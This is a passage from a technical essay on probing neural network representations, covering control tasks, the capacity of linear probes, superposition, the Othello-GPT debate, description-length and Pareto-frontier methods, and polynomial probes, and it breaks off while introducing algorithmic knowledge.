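1. Take every distinct word in the corpus and draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags for it at random, with common tags more likely.
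2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective in every sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

The network could not have learned the random tags during training, so to predict them a probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise the tag assigned to it. A high score on the control task therefore means that the probe has a large capacity to memorise, and that its score on the real task may be partly due to memorisation.

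Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first contextual layer of ELMo. For a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one (a weighted sum of products between two words' activations). The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
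| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random control tags. This became the standard evidence that a nonlinear probe's extra accuracy may come from the probe. But the linear probe also learned much of the control task, getting 71% of the random tags right. On dependencies, the nonlinear probe was 3.3 points more accurate on the real labels, and the bilinear probe was not very selective either. Selectivity also depends on a probe's size, since shrinking the hidden layer to ten units recovered much of it on parts of speech with almost no loss of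 accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

Selectivity also depends on the layer. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags, whether real or random.

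Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task looks nothing like language, because a word such as "love" has the same control tag in every sentence, while its real tag depends on context. The best possible solver for a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* found that a probe ranked most selective on another of the paper's tests scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to learning random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length (2020)* instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising makes the message longer, so researchers do not have to adjust the probe's size until it becomes selective.

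Researchers still use control tasks, but they now tailor the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

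A linear decoder can also have no trained weights, so the probe itself learns nothing. Saurez and colleagues took a model's activations for words such as "France", subtracted their average, and used the results as directions for classifying descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, this method picked the correct country out of five 83% of the time and the correct emotion out of six 52% of the time. These scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because they come from the best attention head for each task.

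### How a linear probe can be too generous

A weighted sum sounds like a weak decoder, but in thousands of dimensions it can fit a great deal. Suppose we have d + 1 activations x₁, …, x_{d+1} in d dimensions and want a linear score to match arbitrary labels y_i of −1 or +1:

w·x_i + b = y_i for every i

This is a system of d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. It has a solution for every choice of labels as long as the points are in general position, meaning that no flat subspace of fewer than d dimensions contains them all. Three points in a plane, for example, are in general position unless they lie on a line. A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 such points.

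Capacity does not stop abruptly there. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states in full, gives the number of ways to label N points in general position that a boundary through the origin can separate in n dimensions:

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n−1)]

C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. A boundary with a constant term in 4,096 dimensions corresponds to one through the origin in 4,097 dimensions. When N is 8,194, twice 4,097, the formula gives exactly half of all possible labellings. The number may be lower for real activations. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) explains that fewer labellings are separable when points lie on lower-dimensional structures.

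On a dataset of a few thousand sentences, a perfect fit to the training examples is no evidence of what the network knows, and only held-out accuracy counts. Hewitt and Liang needed a further control because their test sentences reused words from the training sentences, so tags memorised in training also worked at test time.

But held-out accuracy does not show that the network learned anything. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves that two sufficiently wide layers of random ReLU units will, with high probability, make any two finite sets of points linearly separable if the sets are some minimum distance apart. If similar inputs also have similar values of a property, a linear probe on enough random features can predict that property for new inputs too. This is how Alain and Bengio's untrained network made handwritten digits easier to classify.

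Control tasks do not detect this problem. A linear probe on a wide random network would predict a smooth property well and arbitrary labels for new inputs badly, so it would be highly selective. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but if "encodes" means that the network learned the property, we also need to compare the network with an untrained copy.

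### Two pictures behind one accurate probe

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of network in which the same linear probe would succeed. In a "linear world model", the activation is roughly a linear function of the properties of interest and contains little else. In a "kernel machine", the network expands its input into a large number of nonlinear features. A weighted sum of these features could recover the properties, but it could also recover many other things, and most of the variation in the activations is unrelated to the properties.

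They propose three diagnostics to tell these apart:

- **Reverse predictivity** runs the regression backwards, from the properties to the activations, and reports the share of the activations' variance that it explains. With r independent properties, this share cannot exceed the variance in the r directions along which the activations vary most, which gives a ceiling for comparison.
- **Spectral concentration** takes those leading directions, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of each the properties explain linearly.
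- **Out-of-distribution generalisation** trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different visual style.

In a simulation with two known properties, a linear probe could decode them almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. At a width of 1,024, the properties explained only about 20% of the random network's variance. A trained network of the same width also allowed perfect decoding, but the properties explained 78% of its variance, or 99% when training penalised large weights. A high probe score therefore did not show how much of a network's variance the properties explained.

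Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real image models on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The scenes come in two visual styles, and the properties are the figures' twelve position coordinates. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained without labels, with an untrained copy.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions explained by activations | 0.88 | 0.33 |
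| Variance in activations explained by positions | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Same, as a share of the ceiling (one style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Probe's correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe's correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raises the untrained model's score from 0.33 to 0.66, so the probe's training settings account for a good part of the apparent gap. The other measures separate the two models more sharply. The trained model needed its 17 leading directions to capture 90% of the variance that the positions explained, while the untrained copies needed 55 to 59. On photographs of celebrities, trained models reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling and untrained ones 0.07 to 0.11. Training clearly added structure, but that structure was far from a linear world model.

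These numbers do not measure knowledge. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model decoded positions better than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), though positions accounted for less of its variance (0.17 against 0.26). We shouldn't expect twelve coordinates to account for most of the variance in a model that represents thousands of other things. On two benchmarks of simple objects, training improved decoding but lowered reverse predictivity, because the untrained activations varied along few directions. Kutluozen and colleagues themselves say that low scores rule out only a linear world model of the chosen properties. Transfer matters more to someone who plans to use the probe, since a probe that depends on the style of its training images may fail on images in other styles.

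They did not test language models, though they expect the diagnostics to apply there unchanged. They conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. It is not necessary, they argue, because some networks store features linearly in a way that linear probes cannot read.

### Superposition

A network can store more features than it has dimensions if only a few of them are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so when one feature is present, others appear faintly present too, which they call interference.

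In an extreme case, a feature can have its own direction and still be undetectable by a linear probe. Suppose an activation with two coordinates stores three features, with directions a₁ = (1, 1), a₂ = (3, 0) and a₃ = (0, 3), and at most one feature is present at a time. The possible activations are those three points and (0, 0). Because (1, 1) is the average of the other three points, a linear probe's score there is the average of its scores at those points. That score can't be higher than all the others, so no cutoff can pick out the first feature. A nonlinear decoder can detect it by checking whether the activation is near (1, 1).

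Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the two properties linear representation and linear accessibility. A network has the first if its activations are sums of feature directions, and the second if linear probes can recover the features. For a probe with weights b₁ that looks for feature 1,

b₁·activation = z₁(b₁·a₁) + z₂(b₁·a₂) + … + z_m(b₁·a_m)

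Every term after the first is interference. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that amplifying the activation does not help, because it scales the signal and the interference equally. If at most k features are present, each with strength at most 1, and every overlap b₁·a_j is smaller than ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. High-dimensional spaces can contain a huge number of directions that overlap this little.

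Garg and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, linear probes need at least (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions to recover all m features, and that k² log m dimensions are enough. The lower bound still holds if the probe adds a constant and a simple nonlinear output function. About k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features that could have produced the activation.

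*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a million features (m), of which 100 (k) are present at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding, while a typical activation has 4,096. These figures assume that all the unknown constants equal 1, and they fall outside the range of the theorem. Its lower bound requires an error tolerance above √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 2.2 here, but the features range only from −1 to 1. The example shows how differently the two formulas grow, but not that linear probes fail in a model of that size.

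The bound is also a worst case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the bound applies to reading every feature accurately in every allowed combination, and that average accuracy on a particular kind of data can be much higher. A researcher who probes for one property on ordinary text may never encounter the combinations that cause errors.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues built simulations that do contain such combinations. For example, feature 1 might always appear with feature 2 during training and with feature 3 in the test. A probe can learn weights that work for the first pairing but fail for the second. In simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes were right 83% of the time on new combinations. A method that first learned the feature directions and then searched for a sparse explanation of each activation was right 92% of the time. The search reached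 about 97% when it was given the true directions. With more than 500 features, the method that had to learn the directions did so badly that it fell behind the linear probe.

On real language models, the two methods performed nearly the same. Across eight text-classification datasets, linear probes on Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.6% accuracy and the sparse method 95.8%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.2% and 92.4%. But these tests used familiar combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-text benchmark that holds some combinations out of training. So far, the case that superposition makes linear probes fail in practice rests mostly on theory and simulation.

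### Curved and multi-dimensional features

Some features do not correspond to a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in models doing addition. Another study found that a recurrent network stored the positions of tokens in concentric shells.

A linear probe can answer some questions about a circular representation but not others. Suppose the twelve months are equally spaced around a circle in calendar order. A straight line can separate any one month from the other eleven, so linear probes can identify every month. A line can also separate the summer months from the rest, because they form an unbroken arc. But the months with 31 days don't form an unbroken arc, because February and April fall between January, March and May. No linear probe on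 the circle can pick them out, even though the activation identifies the month and therefore how many days it has. The network may also store the length of the month separately, elsewhere in the activation.

A linear method can also miss things that a model demonstrably knows. Lee and colleagues describe work that looked for linear maps from a model's activation for a subject, such as a country, to its activation for a related object, such as its capital. These maps worked for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, even though the model had learned both relations well. Later work found that linear maps tended to appear for pairs that occurred together often in the training data.

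Results like these refute what Lee and colleagues call the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear. The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can exclude any feature that fails. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. Specifying the feature matters as much as specifying the rest. In Othello-GPT, relabelling the discs was enough to make a linear probe succeed where it had failed.

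### What a linear success and a linear failure each license

If a linear probe succeeds on held-out data, a single weighted sum of the layer's activations can recover the property for inputs like those in the test. A neuron in the next layer could compute the same sum. If the probe also beats one trained on an untrained copy of the network and one trained on simple features of the input, then training the network made the property easier to recover. These results don't show that any later neuron does recover it, or that the same weights will work on different kinds of input.

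A linear probe's failure supports a much weaker conclusion. With plenty of data, it is good evidence that no weighted sum of the activations predicts those labels well on that dataset. The next layer may still compute the property from the same activations, as network B did with its two bits. The model's own choice between two next tokens is an exception, because the unembedding makes that choice with a weighted sum of the last activation's entries. If a linear probe can't predict the choice from that activation, the likely cause is too little data or a mistake in the experiment.

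## The case for nonlinear probes

A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a network doesn't know something, because networks do not compute linearly. In a transformer, attention multiplies activations from different positions together, and neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) notes, as Davies and Khakzar do, that training mostly does not aim to make information linearly separable. A linear probe will make a network look ignorant of a property that the network stores in some other form.

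Syntax is a well-known candidate for a nonlinear probe. Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a quadratic function of the activations can capture it naturally, while no single direction can.

A nonlinear probe may also succeed by combining simpler properties that the network stores linearly. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that a linear probe could recover a place's coordinates from a language model's activations. Given the activations for two places, a linear probe for the distance between them had an R² of only 0.20. This is expected, because the squared distance is (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)², and a linear probe can't square or multiply coordinates. A nonlinear probe can, but its success wouldn't show that the model had computed the distance.

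### The Othello-GPT episode

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

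Li and colleagues tested whether the network tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of ReLU units. The table gives the lowest error at any layer, in percent.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

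Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, so the linear probe had learned very little about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

They used the network with random weights to check whether the probe was computing the board itself. That network's activations also depend on the moves, so a probe that could reconstruct the board from the moves should have succeeded there too. Instead, the probe's hidden layer barely helped. This was a sensible control, but it showed only that the probe could not compute the whole board. The probe could still have computed the last step.

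Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes neurons that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reverse on even moves. A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was almost perfectly accurate on those moves. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves if he flipped its output.

This happens because a disc's colour is the two-bit product from earlier. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let p be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour, with +1 for black, is

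c = m × p

The colour c equals m on black's turns and −m on white's turns. If the network stores m as a direction, a linear probe can recover the colour from black's turns alone or white's turns alone. Over a whole game, the relationship between c and m reverses with every move and cancels out.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to label the squares of an Othello board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". At the best layer, these probes were right 99.6% of the time. When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", the best linear probe was right 75.0% of the time and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found evidence of a linear board representation, which generally became stronger with depth in deeper models. Yuan and Søgaard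 (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe had extracted two linear features, whose turn it was and whose disc it was, and combined them itself. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something from a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear one.

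Relabelling the squares raised the linear probe's best accuracy by 24.6 points, about as much as adding a hidden layer had (23.7 points). The choice of target property can therefore matter as much as the choice of decoder. But because p × p = 1, the equation above also gives m = c × p, so researchers produce the new labels by multiplying each disc's colour by whose turn it is. The nonlinear probe had to do this same multiplication, and relabelling moves it from the probe into the labels. Requiring probes to be linear therefore doesn't restrict us much if we can choose any labels we like.

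The rules of Othello give an independent reason to prefer the new labels here, because which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Swapping all the colours along with the player leaves the legal moves unchanged. Editing the activations using the new labels also changed the network's moves as expected. So it was too strict to say that Othello-GPT did not know the board. It is less clear whether it also knows which discs are *black*, since it could play legally without working that out.

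### Recent comparisons

A nonlinear probe with a wide enough hidden layer can reproduce any linear probe, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, so two hidden units can pass on a linear score unchanged. In principle, then, the best nonlinear probe does at least as well as the best linear one, but in practice nonlinear probes often do worse on held-out data. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes for information about how something is said, at 19 layers of four audio-language models. The nonlinear probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a linear probe that detected hallucinations in a mixture of Hindi and English had an AUC of 0.893 on the model Mistral, compared with 0.699 for a nonlinear probe.

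Small datasets may explain some of these losses. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) made 12 comparisons on each of two datasets about learning mathematics. The nonlinear probe scored lower in 11 of the 12 on the dataset with 565 examples, but higher in all 12 on the one with 15,384. Its gains on the larger dataset were at most 0.032 in F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A tie or narrow loss for the nonlinear probe is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain nothing more to find. Differences in training may also explain why Garg's nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT closed less than half of the gap to a perfect score.

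Results on spatial tasks are mixed. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) decoded the latitude and longitude of cities from the language models DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. More complex probes consistently beat linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) found no such gap in Llama 3.2, where linear probes recovered relations like "above" and "left" almost perfectly. Their task was easier because prompts like "The cup is above the table" state the relation outright.

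In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids that it received as text. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid and concluded that the model encodes a coarse map nonlinearly. The prompt contained the entire grid, so the probes, rather than the model, could have constructed some of the map. But the model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded maps, which is some evidence that it uses something like them.

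In one study, nonlinear probes scored higher without changing the conclusions. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, described a series of turns in a room and probed for the direction the model should be facing after them. A nonlinear probe raised accuracy on both models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed ahead of LLaMA2-7B. Probe accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B still rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight.

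*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used a nonlinear probe to test whether information about spatial relations disappears in the late layers of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. At the second layer, the probe raised the paper's spatial score to 0.214, but it scored 0.218 on a plain list of the words in the caption, so it did not need CLIP to do that well. At the last layer, it raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086, so if the relation is still there in a nonlinear code, this probe could not find it.

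*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in one of the two internal states of a maze-solving model, nonlinear probes gained up to 17.4 points over linear probes, mostly on whether the start and the goal are connected. The paper keeps its causal conclusions because its interventions remove a single linear direction, which a nonlinear probe does not provide. But interventions limited in this way leave open whether the extra information affects the model's answers.

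Sometimes we can be sure that the probe computed a property itself rather than reading it from the network. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probed PatchTST, a model that forecasts time series, for properties such as volatility. Nonlinear probes already reached their highest accuracy at the embedding layer, which only applies a linear map to the raw data. They could undo that map and compute the volatility themselves. Linear probes were about 30% to 42% accurate at that layer (guessing gives 25%) and gained between 2.9 and 34.5 percentage points after the model first processed each patch of data nonlinearly.

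Control tasks can catch this kind of error. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied 72 combinations of models and tasks. Readouts through the model's output vocabulary failed in 10 of them, and a nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of those 10. Without a control task, the probe would also have appeared to recover object colours in all six models. It ranked the correct colour among its top ten answers 82% to 88% of the time, but it did the same for arbitrary labels 88% to 99% of the time.

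### Paying for the probe by the bit

Instead of banning powerful probes, we can charge for their complexity. Voita and Titov's method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* imagines that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice has to send him the labels. If both already had the same probe p, this would cost

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits,

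which is the probe's total log loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice also has to pay for that. Voita and Titov offer two ways to calculate the price.

The variational code charges for the weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights θ. Training then looks for another distribution β that minimises

KL(β‖α) − E[ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) ]

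where the average is over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. Weights that need little precision are cheap, and the version Voita and Titov use also removes units that are not worth their cost.

In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until all the labels are sent, so Alice never has to send the probe's weights. The message is shorter when the probe needs few examples to predict the labels well.

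Voita and Titov tried this on the part-of-speech control task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo contains word vectors that don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
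| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but sending the random tags took 75% more bits. Accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probe designs, but the description length was always shorter for the real tags. The variational code also pruned units from the probe. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

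Description length also separates trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced all the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones. At layer 1, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

The two codes usually agree, but coreference, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, is an exception. The variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

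This method measures both accuracy and complexity in bits, which determines how to weigh one against the other. But the number of bits a probe needs depends on other choices. In the variational code, it depends on the prior, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that we can always "hack" the prior to favour the probes we like. In the online code, it depends on the training procedure and on how the data is divided into batches.

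The exchange rate also depends on the size of the dataset. Averaged over n labels, the cost is

(cost of the probe)/n + average log loss

With more data, the first term typically shrinks towards zero, because the number of bits needed to describe the probe grows more slowly than n. This leaves the V-entropy of the whole family. If the family contains every function, this entropy is the same for every layer that preserves the input, which is the same problem that unrestricted probing has. Description length is useful for comparing two networks on the same finite dataset, but it does not provide a natural threshold for knowing something.

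Researchers still combine online codes with other checks. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a forecasting model, pairs an online code with a control task whose labels a selective probe should be unable to compress.

### The accuracy–complexity frontier

Pimentel had earlier argued for using the most accurate probe available. In *Pareto Probing*, he and different co-authors treat accuracy and simplicity as separate goals, without specifying how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. On a graph of accuracy against complexity, these probes form the representation's Pareto frontier.

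Judging probes by accuracy alone or simplicity alone leads to absurd results. If only accuracy matters, we learn about the sentence and nothing about the representation. The best representation for simplicity alone is a one-hot encoding, which gives each word its own coordinate and contains nothing else. A word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech, and a lookup table was right 72% to 87% of the time in the five languages Pimentel and colleagues studied.

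If one representation's frontier is above another's at every level of complexity, it is better however accuracy is weighed against complexity. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both fastText and the one-hot encoding beat BERT in this sense when linear probes were limited by the size of their weights. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task being too easy and switched to dependency parsing, in which the probe must work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence.

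They also summarised each frontier by its hypervolume, here the area under it. On this measure, BERT beat fastText in four of the five languages, including English (0.57 against 0.40), but lost slightly in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). The harder task may well be a better test of syntax, but part of the argument for it was that BERT won, as expected. BERT's win is therefore not independent evidence that it knows more syntax.

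We can use the frontier to compare two representations without an exchange rate only when one representation's curve stays above the other's. If the curves cross, neither representation ranks higher overall, and comparing the areas under them reintroduces an exchange rate. The area is also undefined unless we set a maximum complexity.

Above all, we have to decide how to measure a probe's complexity. Pimentel and colleagues tried the rank of the probe's weight matrix, its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of the matrix's size), and how well the probe could memorise shuffled labels. They warn that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure researchers find, and call evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

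### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor try to derive the decoder family from a principle. Suppose two language models always give the same scores to every possible next token. In the last layer, one model has activations h(x) and unembedding matrix U, and the other has h′(x) and U′, so that

U′h′(x) = Uh(x) for every input x

If U′ has full rank, we can solve for h′(x) and get h′(x) = Mh(x) for some matrix M. Under the paper's assumptions, both unembeddings have full rank and the activations span the whole space, so M is invertible. If the unembedding also adds constants, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift b, which gives the affine map h′(x) = Mh(x) + b.

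Lee and Kondor argue that, since the models behave identically, a claim about what one of them represents should not depend on which coordinates it uses. The family should therefore contain, for each of its probes f and any invertible affine map g, the probe that applies g and then f. Such a family is closed under affine maps, so an invertible affine layer neither adds nor removes usable information.

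They also want the family to be shallow, which they define as a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. Every probe's score is then a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only continuous families meeting both conditions are the family containing only the zero function and, for each ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the family of polynomials of degree at most ℓ.

We can see why by starting with functions of one variable. Suppose that whenever f(x) is in V, so is f(ax + b), for any nonzero a and any b.

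1. V contains (f(x + t) − f(x))/t for every t ≠ 0. A finite-dimensional space contains its own limits, and one can show that the functions in V are smooth, so V also contains the derivative f′.
2. Differentiation is therefore a linear map from V to itself. Allowing complex numbers, it has at least one eigenvalue λ if V is not just zero, and only finitely many. The corresponding function satisfies f′ = λf, so it is a multiple of e^(λx).
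3. Replacing x with ax turns e^(λx) into e^(aλx), which has the eigenvalue aλ. If λ were not zero, different values of a would give infinitely many eigenvalues. So λ must be zero.
4. A linear map on a finite-dimensional space whose only eigenvalue is zero gives zero when applied enough times. Some fixed number of derivatives therefore turns every function in V into zero, which means that they are all polynomials of bounded degree.
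5. If the highest degree in V is ℓ, repeated differentiation gives a polynomial of every lower degree. Together these generate all polynomials of degree at most ℓ.

With several variables, the same argument applies along each coordinate, and mixing coordinates gives the remaining terms. For example, a family that contains x₁² must also contain x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)², and therefore x₁x₂. Conversely, substituting an affine map into a polynomial never raises its degree, so all these families meet the conditions.

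Linear probes with a constant term are the case ℓ = 1, and quadratic probes, which can multiply two bits, are the case ℓ = 2. Lee and Kondor encoded two bits in a 64-dimensional activation and tested whether probes could tell if the bits were equal. Linear probes scored 0.501, no better than guessing, and quadratic probes scored 1.000. Lee and Kondor also built harder tests that required a polynomial of degree N, for each N from 2 to 8. Probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance on all of them and could not even fit the 2N training points, while probes of degree N scored at least 0.985 on held-out points.

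They also showed that a probe can fail without invariance. A probe that used only 50 products of coordinates failed completely, with an R² of −18.3, when they applied an affine change of coordinates and kept the same 50 products. A full quadratic probe could be rewritten for the new coordinates and gave the same scores to within rounding error.

On real language models, a full quadratic probe has too many parameters, with about 8.4 million coefficients per output for 4,096 coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore use a rank-1 version, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds linear terms. They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using the scores of 30 linear probes on each word. On three sizes of the language model Pythia, a linear combination of these scores had AUCs of 0.733 to 0.755, the full quadratic probe 0.819 to 0.872, and the rank-1 version 0.901 to 0.955.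 The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it had probably overfitted.

This shows that the rank-1 probe can compare two features, but not that Pythia does. To avoid giving the probe clues about which sentence a word came from, Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from different sentences. Pythia therefore never processed the two words together and could not have worked out whether they agreed, so the AUC of 0.955 is not evidence that it did.

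The theorem is also a weaker argument against ordinary nonlinear probes than it seems. The class of ReLU probes with a fixed number of hidden units is unaffected by affine changes of coordinates, because the first layer can absorb them. It fails the other condition, because the sum of two such probes generally requires more hidden units. But the rank-1 probes fail that condition too, because the sum of two products is usually not a single product. If we relax the condition for them, we need another reason to exclude small ReLU probes.

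Even if we accept both conditions, we still have to choose the degree ℓ. With ℓ = 1 we can't detect a product of two features, and with a high enough ℓ we can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, which is close to allowing any decoder. One option is to report the lowest degree at which a property becomes readable. This is more informative than labeling the property "known" or "unknown", but we still have to decide how accurate the decoding must be for a property to count as readable.

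The invariance argument also applies most clearly to the last layer, where the network's readout is linear. Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could allow richer probes. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* similarly defends linear probes because PatchTST makes its forecasts with a linear map. Both arguments justify a decoder by how the network processes its own activations, and it processes a middle layer's activations with all the layers that follow.

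## The network's own later layers as the decoder

If a decoder should match how the network itself uses a layer, the right decoder for a middle layer is all the layers after it. Unlike a probe, this decoder can distinguish network A from network B in the two-bit example. Only B's later layers multiply the bits, so only B counts as knowing the product.

### Knowledge as what a system can compute

Logicians faced a similar choice when they modelled what networked computers know about each other. In their standard model, a computer knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with the computer's internal state. The computer then knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows, however hard these are to work out. Allowing any decoder has much the same effect, because a neural network then counts as knowing everything that its activations determine.

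Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, object that an agent can act only on knowledge that it can compute. They split the agent's state into data ℓ and an algorithm A. The algorithm takes a statement φ and the data, and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ if

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

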